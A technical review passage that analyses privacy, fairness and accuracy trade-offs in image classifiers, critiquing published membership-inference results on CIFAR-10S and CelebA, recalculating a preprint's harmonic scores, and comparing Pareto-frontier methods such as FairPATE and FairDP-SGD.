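| Overall accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Share labelled as a mainly colour class | 65% | 35% |

This network favours the mainly colour classes on colour images and the mainly grey classes on grey images. Within any one class, its accuracy differs by 30 points between colour and grey images. Its overall accuracy is the same on both because CIFAR-10S is designed with five classes leaning each way, so the differences cancel out. In a dataset of people, a network could likewise be equally accurate for women and men while assigning each the occupations it associates with their gender.

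The bias figure also gives a rough idea of how many errors involve colour. If each class receives about the same number of predictions overall, a bias of 0.15 means that the network assigned 65% of the colour images to mainly colour classes, although only 50% belonged there. So at least 15% of the colour images came from a mainly grey class but received the label of a mainly colour one. The network misclassified 34.6% of the colour images in total, so these mistakes account for at least two-fifths of its errors on them.

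For the ordinary network, the same calculation suggests that colour became the main source of error as accuracy improved. The baseline misclassified 32.7% of the colour images, but its bias of 0.01 implies a net shift of only about 1% of them. After all six changes, the network misclassified 13.2%, and the net shift was about 9%. The changes removed most of the other errors but made the network rely more on colour.

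The final ordinary network was probably more accurate than the baseline on rare combinations of class and colour too, though it gained less on them than on common ones. Given its total number of errors and the size of the shift, its accuracy on colour images from mainly grey classes must have been between about 74% and 82%. The baseline's overall accuracy on colour images was 67.3%, and its low bias suggests that its accuracy on colour images from those classes was similar. For the private network the possible range is 31% to 70%, so we can't tell from the published figures whether its accuracy on rare combinations rose or fell.

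The ninefold growth in bias is an imprecise figure. A baseline rounded to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true factor could be between about 6 and 19. The formula also takes the larger of two counts for every class, so chance differences always push the measured bias slightly above zero. The increase of about 0.08 is more reliable than the ratio.

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* shows that better accuracy on CIFAR-10S does not require more bias. The ordinary ResNet-18 had an average accuracy of 88.5% and a bias of 0.074. The researchers gave the network two final layers, trained one on colour images and the other on grey ones, and added their scores at test time. Accuracy rose to 92.0%, and bias fell to 0.004. The experiment did not measure leakage, but it suggests that the rise in bias came from techniques that improve training without discouraging the use of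 colour.

### Faces in CelebA

On CelebA, Hassanpour and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision, which summarises how well a network ranks pictures with an attribute above pictures without it. They weighted the pictures so that women with the attribute and men with the attribute had the same total weight. If 800 women and 200 men are smiling, for example, each smiling man has a weight of 2.5 and each smiling woman 0.625.

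| Training | Mean average precision | Bias | Attack AUC, all attributes | Attack AUC, skew of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.3% | 0.011 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Baseline with the changes | 77.8% | 0.019 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| ε = 8 | 54.6% | 0.013 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| ε = 8 with the changes | 66.1% | 0.024 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

As on the skewed CIFAR datasets, the changes raised both performance and bias, though the effect on bias was small. If women make up 80% of the people with an attribute, a bias of 0.024 means they make up 82.4% of those the network labels with it. Differential privacy alone barely affected this measure of bias, though it lowered precision by almost 20 points.

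Without DP, the changes lowered attack AUC on CelebA, whereas they had raised it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CelebA network was larger and pretrained, and apparently used one fewer change, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered. They do show that these techniques neither always increase nor always reduce leakage.

Results were also worse for attributes with a stronger gender skew. Compared with the baseline, the private network with the changes lost 8.96 points of precision on attributes with a skew of at least 80%, and 7.43 points on the others. Attack AUC was higher for the more skewed attributes. Skew may not be the only cause, since some strongly skewed attributes, such as baldness, are rare.

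Again, a fairness intervention gave a better combination of precision and bias. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, oversampling the rarer pairings of attribute and gender raised weighted precision from 74.7% to 77.6% and lowered bias from 0.010 to −0.061. This precision nearly matches the 77.8% in the table, and the negative bias means the predictions were less skewed than the true labels. The comparison is approximate because the networks were different.

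Hassanpour and colleagues measured leakage and bias in the same networks, but they averaged attack AUC over attributes rather than separately for each gender, so their results don't show whether women or men were more exposed.

### Whether the attack detected colour

With DP at ε = 8 and all six changes, attack AUC was 0.53 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10S. Hassanpour and colleagues conclude that biased training data greatly weakens differential privacy's protection. Another explanation is that the attack was comparing sets of images with different colour mixes.

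A fair membership-inference test needs members and non-members from the same population. The preprint describes only an all-colour and an all-grey test set, and does not state which images served as non-members in the attack. If they came from these test sets, an attacker could do well without learning anything about membership. In the training set, 95% of the images have their class's usual colour, compared with 50% in the two test sets combined. Guessing "member" for every image with its class's usual colour would give an AUC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.50)/2, or about 0.73.

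If all the non-members came from the colour test set, the difference would be even larger, because every grey image would be a member and a colour image from a mainly grey class would almost certainly be a non-member. The next table gives the AUC of the best possible guess from class and colour alone.

| Source of the non-members | 75% skew | 95% skew |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images with the training set's colour mix | 0.50 | 0.50 |
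| Colour and grey test sets combined | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Colour test set only, or grey test set only | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The attacks use the network's outputs, not the images, but the outputs can reveal whether an image is in colour. When it is, the network gives more confidence to classes made up mainly of colour images. An attack classifier trained on the outputs for known members and non-members could learn this pattern.

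The same explanation would account for two other findings. Attack AUC was higher at 95% skew than at 75% (lower two rows of the table). Differential privacy (DP) barely reduced attack AUC, from 0.85 to 0.82 with all six changes and not at all for the baseline. This would be because DP hides the influence of any one image, but not a colour pattern shared by thousands.

Differential privacy also limits the AUC that any attack can reach. With the μ that Gomez and colleagues use to describe DP-SGD, the limit is Φ(μ/√2), which is about 0.88 at ε = 8 and 0.58 at ε = 1. An AUC of 0.82 at ε = 8 is therefore possible in theory, though surprisingly high for an ordinary attack. But Hassanpour and colleagues tested ε from 1 to 8, and report that the private CIFAR-10S networks leaked more than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had an AUC of 0.65. If that holds at ε = 1, the attack exceeded the limit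 of 0.58 for a fair test. Either the members and non-members would have come from different populations, or the privacy accounting or the software would have been wrong.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, demonstrated the problem with mismatched populations on census records, not images. They trained networks to predict income using only women's records, and drew the non-members equally from women and men. They deleted the gender column and gave the attacks no information about the mismatch. Even against a network trained with DP at ε = 0.01, the attack did about as well as against one trained without DP on a balanced set. When the training set consisted mostly of men, the attack could do worse than guessing, so a mismatch can also hide leakage. They stress that these results do not violate DP's guarantee, which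 does not cover what the training records have in common.

The CIFAR-10S baseline without DP fits the colour explanation less well. Its bias was only 0.01, so its predicted labels hardly depended on colour, yet its attack AUC was already 0.85. AUC did not rise as the network came to rely more on colour. The full set of confidences might reveal colour even when the predicted label does not, but the published results can't confirm this.

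An auditor could settle the question by training a second network on different images with the same skew, then running the attack on the original members and non-members. The second network would have trained on neither set, so any AUC above 0.5 would come from the difference in colour mix. Until someone runs this control, the figures of 0.82 and 0.85 are poor evidence that biased data makes people easier to identify. CelebA is better evidence because its training and test pictures come from the same collection. With DP and the changes, its strongly skewed attributes had an AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.53 for all attributes.

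### Removing the most exposed images

Hassanpour and colleagues also extended the privacy onion experiment of Carlini and colleagues to all three measures. They removed the 5,000 training images that the neural-network attack most confidently identified as members, then retrained the network. They repeated this twice more, removing 15,000 of the 50,000 images in total. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the skewed versions of both, with and without DP.

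Accuracy fell each time exposed images were removed, and bias tended to rise. Attack AUC stayed the same or fell slightly, so the removals did little for privacy. The researchers suggest that bias rose because the removals hurt accuracy on under-represented images. This is plausible, since rare images are often the most exposed, and removing many of them would hurt a class that has only 250 images of its rarer kind. Even so, the researchers' combined harmonic score improved in some of the private experiments.

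The experiment has weaker controls than the original. Unlike Carlini and colleagues, Hassanpour and colleagues do not describe a comparison with deleting random images, so part of the lost accuracy may come from training on 30% fewer images. They also ranked images with a single attack that does not account for how hard each image is, whereas Carlini and colleagues used LiRA and 200,000 networks. A steady AUC is consistent with the onion effect, but confirming the effect would require comparing the attack's success on the same remaining images before and after each removal.

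The possible colour problem also affects this result on CIFAR-10S. If the attack detects colour, then using it to select images for removal means selecting them partly by colour, so each removal could change the skew of the training set. The rise in bias might then come from the new colour mix rather than the loss of unusual images.

Removing images also weakens the formal privacy guarantee for the private networks. Whether an image stays in the training set depends on an attack that used all the others, so the selection can reveal information about those others. The stated ε = 8 covers the final training run but not this selection, just as it does not cover tuning a learning rate on private data.

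## One score or a frontier: ways to compare models on all three

A developer who has measured accuracy, leakage and bias often finds that no network is best on all three. One way to choose is to combine the measures into a single score, which ranks the networks but requires a judgement about how much each measure matters. The alternative is to keep the measures separate and discard a network only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Someone then has to choose among the remaining networks, which form the frontier.

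### The harmonic score

Hassanpour and colleagues rescale each measure so that 0 is the worst value and 1 the best. Attack AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so they compute a scaled AUC of 2 × (AUC − 0.5) and subtract it from 1. Bias on the skewed CIFAR datasets lies between 0 and 0.5, so they double it and subtract the result from 1. Accuracy stays as it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three results:

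HS = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/(1 − scaled AUC) + 1/(1 − scaled bias)).

The finished private network on CIFAR-10S, for example, had an accuracy of 65.3%, an attack AUC of 0.82 and a bias of 0.15. These convert to component scores of 0.653 for accuracy, 0.36 for privacy and 0.70 for fairness. Their ordinary average is 0.571, but their harmonic mean is 0.523 because it gives more weight to the lowest value.

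The score is meant to prevent a network from making up for very poor privacy with excellent accuracy. If the lowest component is m, the score can't exceed 3m/(1 + 2m), even when the other two are perfect. Hassanpour and colleagues illustrate this with two cases with the same ordinary average. Components of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5. For components of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their preprint reports about 0.136, but the formula gives 0.229, so the low value does reduce the score, but by less than the example suggests.

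### Recalculating the published scores

The preprint's main table of scores has a more serious error. The table below shows the scores recalculated from the accuracy, AUC and bias that the preprint reports beside them. The last column replaces bias with the accuracy gap between colour and grey images, using 1 minus the gap as the fairness component.

| Network | Printed score | Recalculated score | Score with the accuracy gap |
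|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S, ε = 8 | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.565 |
| CIFAR-10S, no DP | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100S, ε = 8 | 0.618 | 0.467 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-100S, no DP | 0.566 | 0.621 | 0.730 |

On CIFAR-100S, the private network has the higher printed score, but the ordinary network is far ahead when the scores are recalculated. Rounding can't explain the difference. The private network's accuracy of 37.3% would cap its score at 0.64 even with no leakage or bias, and it had an attack AUC of 0.68 and a bias of 0.27. The ordinary network's printed score is easier to explain, because the preprint's text gives a conflicting bias figure of 0.27, which would produce a score of 0.568. That would still be higher than the private network's recalculated score.

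The preprint is also inconsistent about this result. According to its introduction, differential privacy lowers the score on CIFAR-100S, but according to a later section, it improves the balance between the three measures. The recalculation supports the introduction. All these figures come from the 2024 preprint, not from Hassanpour and colleagues' 2025 journal version.

On CIFAR-10S, the recalculated scores differ by 0.002. Rounding the AUC to two decimals can shift the private network's score by about 0.007 in either direction, so the scores don't show which network is better. With the accuracy gap as the fairness measure, the private network leads by 0.021, which is too large for rounding to reverse. Its accuracy was almost identical on colour and grey images, whereas the ordinary network was 1.7 points more accurate on colour.

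Bias is the better fairness measure for this dataset because the accuracy gap does not show errors that cancel out. But on a dataset of people, a developer may have good reasons to choose either measure, and the choice could determine which network ranks first.

### What an improvement is worth

Any combined score sets an exchange rate between its components. In a harmonic mean, the effect of a small improvement varies inversely with the square of the component, so the rate depends on the components' current values. For the private CIFAR-10S network, lowering attack AUC from 0.82 to 0.81 raises the score as much as raising accuracy from 65.3% to 72.2%. For the private CIFAR-100S network, lowering AUC from 0.68 to 0.67 has the same effect as gaining only 0.7 points of accuracy. These rates follow from the formula rather than from a practical consideration such as the harm that a leak would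 cause.

The score can favour a much less accurate model. After the first three changes to training, Hassanpour and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10S network had 70.6% accuracy, an AUC of 0.83 and a bias of 0.05, which gives a score of 0.549. The finished network had 86.0% accuracy, an AUC of 0.85 and a bias of 0.09, which gives 0.525. A developer who followed the score would lose 15 points of accuracy for small reductions in bias (0.04) and AUC (0.02). The AUCs may also partly reflect the colour of the images instead of their membership. With the AUCs measured on ordinary CIFAR-10, 0.53 for the private network and 0.65 for the ordinary one, the finished ordinary CIFAR-10S network would have a clear lead, scoring 0.787 against 0.746 for the private one.

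Scores from different tasks aren't comparable either. The formula rescales AUC so that a useless attack gives a perfect privacy component, but it doesn't rescale accuracy to allow for lucky guesses. A classifier that guesses at random leaks nothing and has no bias. On ten balanced classes it has 10% accuracy and scores 0.25, but on two classes it has 50% accuracy and scores 0.75, which is higher than any score in the table above. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing before rescaling would fix this.

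Hassanpour and colleagues acknowledge that the score may oversimplify how the three measures interact. It is still useful as a quick warning that one measure is very poor, provided the three values are reported with it.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

A comparison without exchange rates needs a rule for when one network is plainly better. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier of Fairness, Privacy*, use the standard one. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss of model θ on objective i, with lower values better. Model θ′ dominates θ if

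ℓ_i(θ′) ≤ ℓ_i(θ) for every objective i, and ℓ_j(θ′) < ℓ_j(θ) for at least one objective j.

The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. As long as every component is above zero, a dominating model also has a higher harmonic score, so the model with the highest score is always on the frontier. Most models on the frontier have lower scores.

Hassanpour and colleagues trained seven ordinary and seven private networks on CIFAR-10S, from the baseline to the version with all six changes. When accuracy, attack AUC and bias are the objectives, four of the 14 are dominated, which leaves ten on the frontier.

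| Dominated network | Accuracy, AUC, bias | A network that dominates it | Accuracy, AUC, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private baseline | 53.7%, 0.85, 0.04 | Ordinary baseline | 66.6%, 0.85, 0.01 |
| Private, group normalisation | 56.2%, 0.85, 0.06 | Ordinary baseline | 66.6%, 0.85, 0.01 |
| Private, group normalisation and better batch size | 60.6%, 0.84, 0.07 | Ordinary, same two changes | 68.3%, 0.83, 0.03 |
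| Ordinary, group normalisation | 66.7%, 0.83, 0.03 | Ordinary, group normalisation and better batch size | 68.3%, 0.83, 0.03 |

The other ten remain on the frontier, including the finished private network and the ordinary baseline, which differ greatly in bias. The finished private network has a higher AUC and more bias than the version before it, and it stays only because it is about 0.2 points more accurate. A difference that small could disappear in another set of runs, so the test for dominance needs a margin for random variation. Without one, a lucky run can keep a poor network on the frontier.

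Yaghini and colleagues prefer a frontier to a weighted score because choosing among the models on the frontier is not a purely technical decision. In their example, a face classifier at ε = 3 answers 84% of queries when predictions may differ between groups by at most 5 points. Raising that limit to 10 points lets it answer 89% and increases accuracy by 1.5 points. Whether these gains justify the extra disparity depends on what the classifier is for. They suggest that a regulator could use a frontier to set limits on disparity and ε, and developers could then maximise accuracy within those limits.

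However, a published frontier contains only the models someone trained, so better tuning can move it. The tuning experiments on private networks found large differences at the same ε. A frontier drawn with a badly tuned private baseline would exaggerate the trade-offs that privacy requires.

### Comparing whole training methods with hypervolume

A training method usually produces many models, one for each setting, and a developer may want to compare entire methods. Hypervolume gives each method a single score. To compute it, the developer rescales every measure so that higher is better and chooses a reference point that represents the worst acceptable values. The score is the volume of all combinations of values beyond that point that at least one of the method's models equals or beats on every measure.

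Take four hypothetical models from two methods.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Model B dominates C, and models A, B and D are on the frontier. With a reference point of zero on every measure, model A covers a box of volume 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.252, and B covers 0.336. Their boxes overlap in a region of 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.192, so method 1 has a hypervolume of 0.252 + 0.336 − 0.192 = 0.396. C adds nothing because its box lies inside B's. Method 2 has only model D, but its hypervolume is slightly larger, at 0.405.

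If we treat accuracy below 0.5 as useless and move the reference point for accuracy to 0.5, the hypervolume of method 1 falls to 0.166 and that of method 2 to 0.135, so method 1 wins. Hypervolume avoids fixed exchange rates between the measures, but it still depends on the scale and the reference point, so researchers should state both before they see the results.

The PFairDP pipeline of Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023) automates the search for the frontier between fairness, privacy and accuracy on tabular data. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier ones, so it can find good settings with fewer training runs than a full grid search. As with any tuning on private data, a complete privacy accounting would have to include the search.

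### FairPATE and FairDP-SGD

Yaghini and colleagues built two methods for finding such frontiers on images. Both limit demographic disparity, the difference between a group's share of predictions for a class and everyone else's. For group z and class k,

Γ(z, k) = Pr[Ŷ = k | Z = z] − Pr[Ŷ = k | Z ≠ z],

and the model meets the limit γ if no group exceeds it for any class.

#### Refusing queries to protect privacy and parity

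FairPATE extends PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), an alternative to DP-SGD that needs some unlabelled public images.

1. Split the private images into separate parts and train one network, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Show the teachers a public image and count their votes for each class.
3. Add noise to the highest count. If the result is below a threshold T, refuse to label the image.
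4. Otherwise, add new noise to the counts and take the class with the most votes.
5. Refuse this label too if adding it to the labels given so far would push the group's disparity to γ or above.
6. Train a new network, the student, on the labelled public images and release only the student.

A private image affects only one teacher, and therefore at most one vote. When most teachers agree, one vote rarely changes the outcome, so the privacy loss is low. FairPATE adds step 5, which applies only after the system has labelled a minimum number of images from the group, because a disparity estimated from a few images would be unreliable.

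Suppose FairPATE has labelled 30 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men as smiling, with γ = 0.05. The teachers then vote that another woman is smiling. Accepting the label would raise the women's share to 31/101, or 30.7%, which is 5.7 points above the men's share and more than γ allows. FairPATE therefore refuses the label, even if the woman is smiling.

The released student applies the same test to its users' queries, because otherwise its predictions could exceed the limit. It therefore needs each person's group as an input. Whether it answers can also depend on earlier queries, so it might answer a query about one photograph and refuse an identical one an hour later. Some refusals result from choosing demographic parity as the fairness measure. If a larger share of women than men smile, even a perfect classifier would have to refuse some queries to keep the shares predicted as smiling close.

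#### A penalty computed on public images

FairDP-SGD keeps DP-SGD's clipping and noise but adds a penalty of λ times the largest disparity to the loss. Counts of predicted labels have no useful gradient, so the method computes the disparity from a softmax sharpened until it almost picks a single class. It estimates the disparity on public images, which need group labels but no class labels. This uses none of the privacy budget, whereas estimating it on the private images would use some. The trained model also rejects queries that would break the limit on disparity.

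Balancing the private data before training would be simpler, but Yaghini and colleagues prove that this can weaken the guarantee. They analyse a procedure that deletes images from the larger of two groups until the disparity in the labels is within γ. Adding one image to the smaller group can let the larger group keep others, so one person's image can change several places in the training set. The ε that they can prove for the whole process is K times the ε of the training run, with

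K = 2 + ⌈2γ / (1 − γ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For any γ above 0 and up to one third, K is 3, so training at ε = 2 gives a guarantee of only ε = 6. The value of δ grows as well.

#### Results on faces and digits

They tested both methods on five image datasets: CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace, CheXpert and ColorMNIST, a coloured version of the handwritten digits. On UTKFace, the task was to classify gender, and the groups were five racial categories. UTKFace has 23,705 images and FairPATE used 100 teachers, so each teacher trained on fewer than 240 images. A group that made up 2% of the data would supply about five images to each teacher.

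The next table shows the UTKFace results for different aims. Coverage is the share of queries that the model answers. The last column multiplies accuracy by coverage, which assumes that accuracy counts only the answered queries.

| Aim and method | ε | Largest disparity | Accuracy | Coverage | Correct answers, share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low disparity, FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 78% | 65% |
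| Low disparity, FairDP-SGD | 8.0 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 72% | 58% |
| Low ε, FairPATE | 2.0 | 0.13 | 74.0% | 98% | 73% |
| Low ε, FairDP-SGD | 2.0 | 0.15 | 75.3% | 99% | 75% |
| High accuracy, FairPATE | 10.0 | 0.20 | 82.9% | 97% | 80% |
| High accuracy, FairDP-SGD | 10.0 | 0.10 | 81.3% | 96% | 78% |

If coverage is left out, the low-disparity FairPATE model dominates the one chosen for high accuracy, with a lower ε, a twentieth of the disparity and slightly higher accuracy. But it refuses 22% of queries instead of 3%, and correctly answers 65% of all queries instead of 80%. Coverage therefore has to be a fourth objective for any model that can refuse queries. It should also be measured for each group, because a system could achieve equal shares of predictions by refusing one group's queries far more often.

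Yaghini and colleagues conclude that FairPATE outperforms FairDP-SGD, especially at larger values of ε. On UTKFace, this holds for accuracy at ε of about 8 to 10, though they note that better tuning might improve FairDP-SGD. On ColorMNIST, the result depends on the privacy budget. At ε = 1 and a disparity of 0.10, FairDP-SGD reached 88.8% accuracy with full coverage, while FairPATE reached 73.8%. That FairDP-SGD model also dominates the FairPATE model chosen for high accuracy, which reached 88.5% at ε = 2.87.

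They also compared FairPATE with two versions of PATE that handle fairness only when training the student. On UTKFace at a disparity of 0.01, FairPATE was 1.2 and 2.4 points more accurate, with a lower ε. They explain that PATE uses privacy budget on labels that the fairness rule later discards, whereas FairPATE can save that budget. This saving is open to question because FairPATE takes the noisy vote before it checks fairness, so a refusal can still reveal something about the vote. The fairness check adds no privacy loss if the accounting already includes the vote, but the vote itself must be included.

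UTKFace and FairFace, both used to classify gender with race as the group, gave frontiers with similar shapes but different accuracies. Yaghini and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator without access to private data could set limits using a similar public dataset. CelebA and CheXpert gave frontiers of different shapes, so the approach depends on finding a close match.

### Epsilon and attack success are not interchangeable

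Yaghini and colleagues use ε as the privacy axis, while the harmonic score uses attack AUC. The value of ε limits how well any possible attack can work, whereas attack AUC measures how well one attack worked on one network.

Changing the metric for one property can change which models are on the frontier. In the CIFAR-10S comparison above, ordinary networks dominated three private ones when privacy was measured by attack AUC. If privacy is measured by ε instead, those three return to the frontier, because an ordinary network has no finite ε and so cannot match them on privacy. Only one of the 14 networks is then dominated.

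Epsilon also does not measure how leakage varies between groups. Every group in a training set has the same ε under DP-SGD, even if an attack identifies many more members of one group than of another. A frontier that uses ε to measure privacy can therefore show whether predictions differ between groups, but not whether some groups are more exposed to membership inference.

Heuristic defences have no ε, so they would all look equally bad on an ε axis. Low-noise DP-SGD would look almost as bad, even though *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* found that it protected the most exposed images much better than heuristic defences did at similar accuracy. An axis based on average attack success can instead make a defence look safe while a few images remain exposed.

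Even two values of ε may not be comparable. Better accounting can lower ε without changing the network. PATE's accounting also gives a lower ε when the teachers agree strongly, so its ε depends on the private images, whereas DP-SGD's depends only on the training settings. Comparing FairPATE with FairDP-SGD at equal ε therefore compares two different kinds of guarantee. Running the same attacks on both would help show whether their actual leakage is similar, but Yaghini and colleagues reported no attacks.

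A comparison should report ε and attack success together. If a private network has a high ε and low attack success, the attack may be weak or the guarantee may be loose. Attack success above the limit that ε implies points to an error in the test or in the guarantee.

### Shared tools for testing

Results from different papers are hard to combine when each uses its own attack, dataset and fairness measure. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) offers a Python library for testing how a defence against one risk affects other risks. Of the 11 earlier libraries the paper surveyed, none covered security, privacy and fairness together, and none supported tests of these effects.

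The library builds on a systematisation by Duddu and colleagues, which identified overfitting and memorisation as the main causes of such side effects. A defence changes how much a model overfits or memorises, and attacks for other risks exploit those properties. The size of the model, the size of the dataset and the distance of examples from the decision boundary also matter. Knowing these factors helps researchers predict which side effects to look for, but they still have to measure them. Group DRO, for example, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for CelebA's rarest group without lowering that group's measured leakage.

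Amulet covers eight risks, including membership inference and discriminatory behaviour. It provides LiRA as the membership-inference attack and DP-SGD as the defence. For fairness, it provides adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to guess a person's group from the classifier's outputs and trains the classifier to prevent this. Its fairness measures include demographic parity and equalized odds, and its datasets include CIFAR-10 and CelebA. A researcher could train one CelebA classifier normally, another with DP-SGD and a third with adversarial debiasing, then apply the same attack and fairness measures to all three.

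Waheed and colleagues chose breadth over depth, which limits what the library's default tests can show. The library includes only one membership inference attack and reports its TPR at an FPR of 1%, ten times the usual rate. If a tenth of the candidates are members, then even if the attack finds every member at that FPR, only 92% of the candidates it flags as members are members, short of the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require. The listed leakage measures also don't include separate figures for groups or for the most exposed images. Researchers can add modules for these without changing the existing ones.

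### A minimum report for a fair comparison

A comparison of training methods on all three properties should publish at least the following for every network.

- Data: the sources of members and non-members, with the same mix of classes and groups in both. If the mix could differ, run the attack on a control network that trained on neither set. Its AUC should be close to 0.5.
- Accuracy: training and test accuracy, overall and for each group, with the spread over at least five runs. Tune the private and ordinary networks separately. If a network can refuse queries, add each group's coverage and the share of all its queries that receive a correct answer.
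- Leakage: attack AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, overall and for each group, from LiRA and at least one different type of attack. Train the shadow models in the same way as the target. State the number of guesses about non-members, since it takes 10,000 to allow ten false positives.
- The most exposed images: the TPR on canaries that suit the training method, so that a low average cannot conceal a few exposed people.
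- Attack thresholds: results with thresholds set on shadow models as well as on the target. Jebreel (2026) points out that evaluators often rely on the target's own labels.
- Formal guarantee: ε, δ, the accounting method and the noise settings, or a statement that there is no guarantee. Specify whether it covers one image or all of a person's images, and whether it includes tuning, pretraining and any selection of data.
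- Fairness: the accuracy gap, worst-group accuracy and, for yes-or-no labels, the equalized odds difference, each with its formula. Add bias amplification where the training data link a group to a class.
- Comparison: the original values for every network, with a mark on those that another network dominates by more than the variation between runs. If there is a combined score, give its formula and recalculate it with a second fairness measure.

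Much of this can come from one set of networks. If a developer trains 64 networks with each method, leaving a different random part of the data out of each, the networks can be used to measure the spread in accuracy and as shadow models, while the left-out data provide non-members from each group. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes per network for CIFAR-10. At that rate, training 64 networks with an ordinary method would take about six and a half hours. Private training would take longer.
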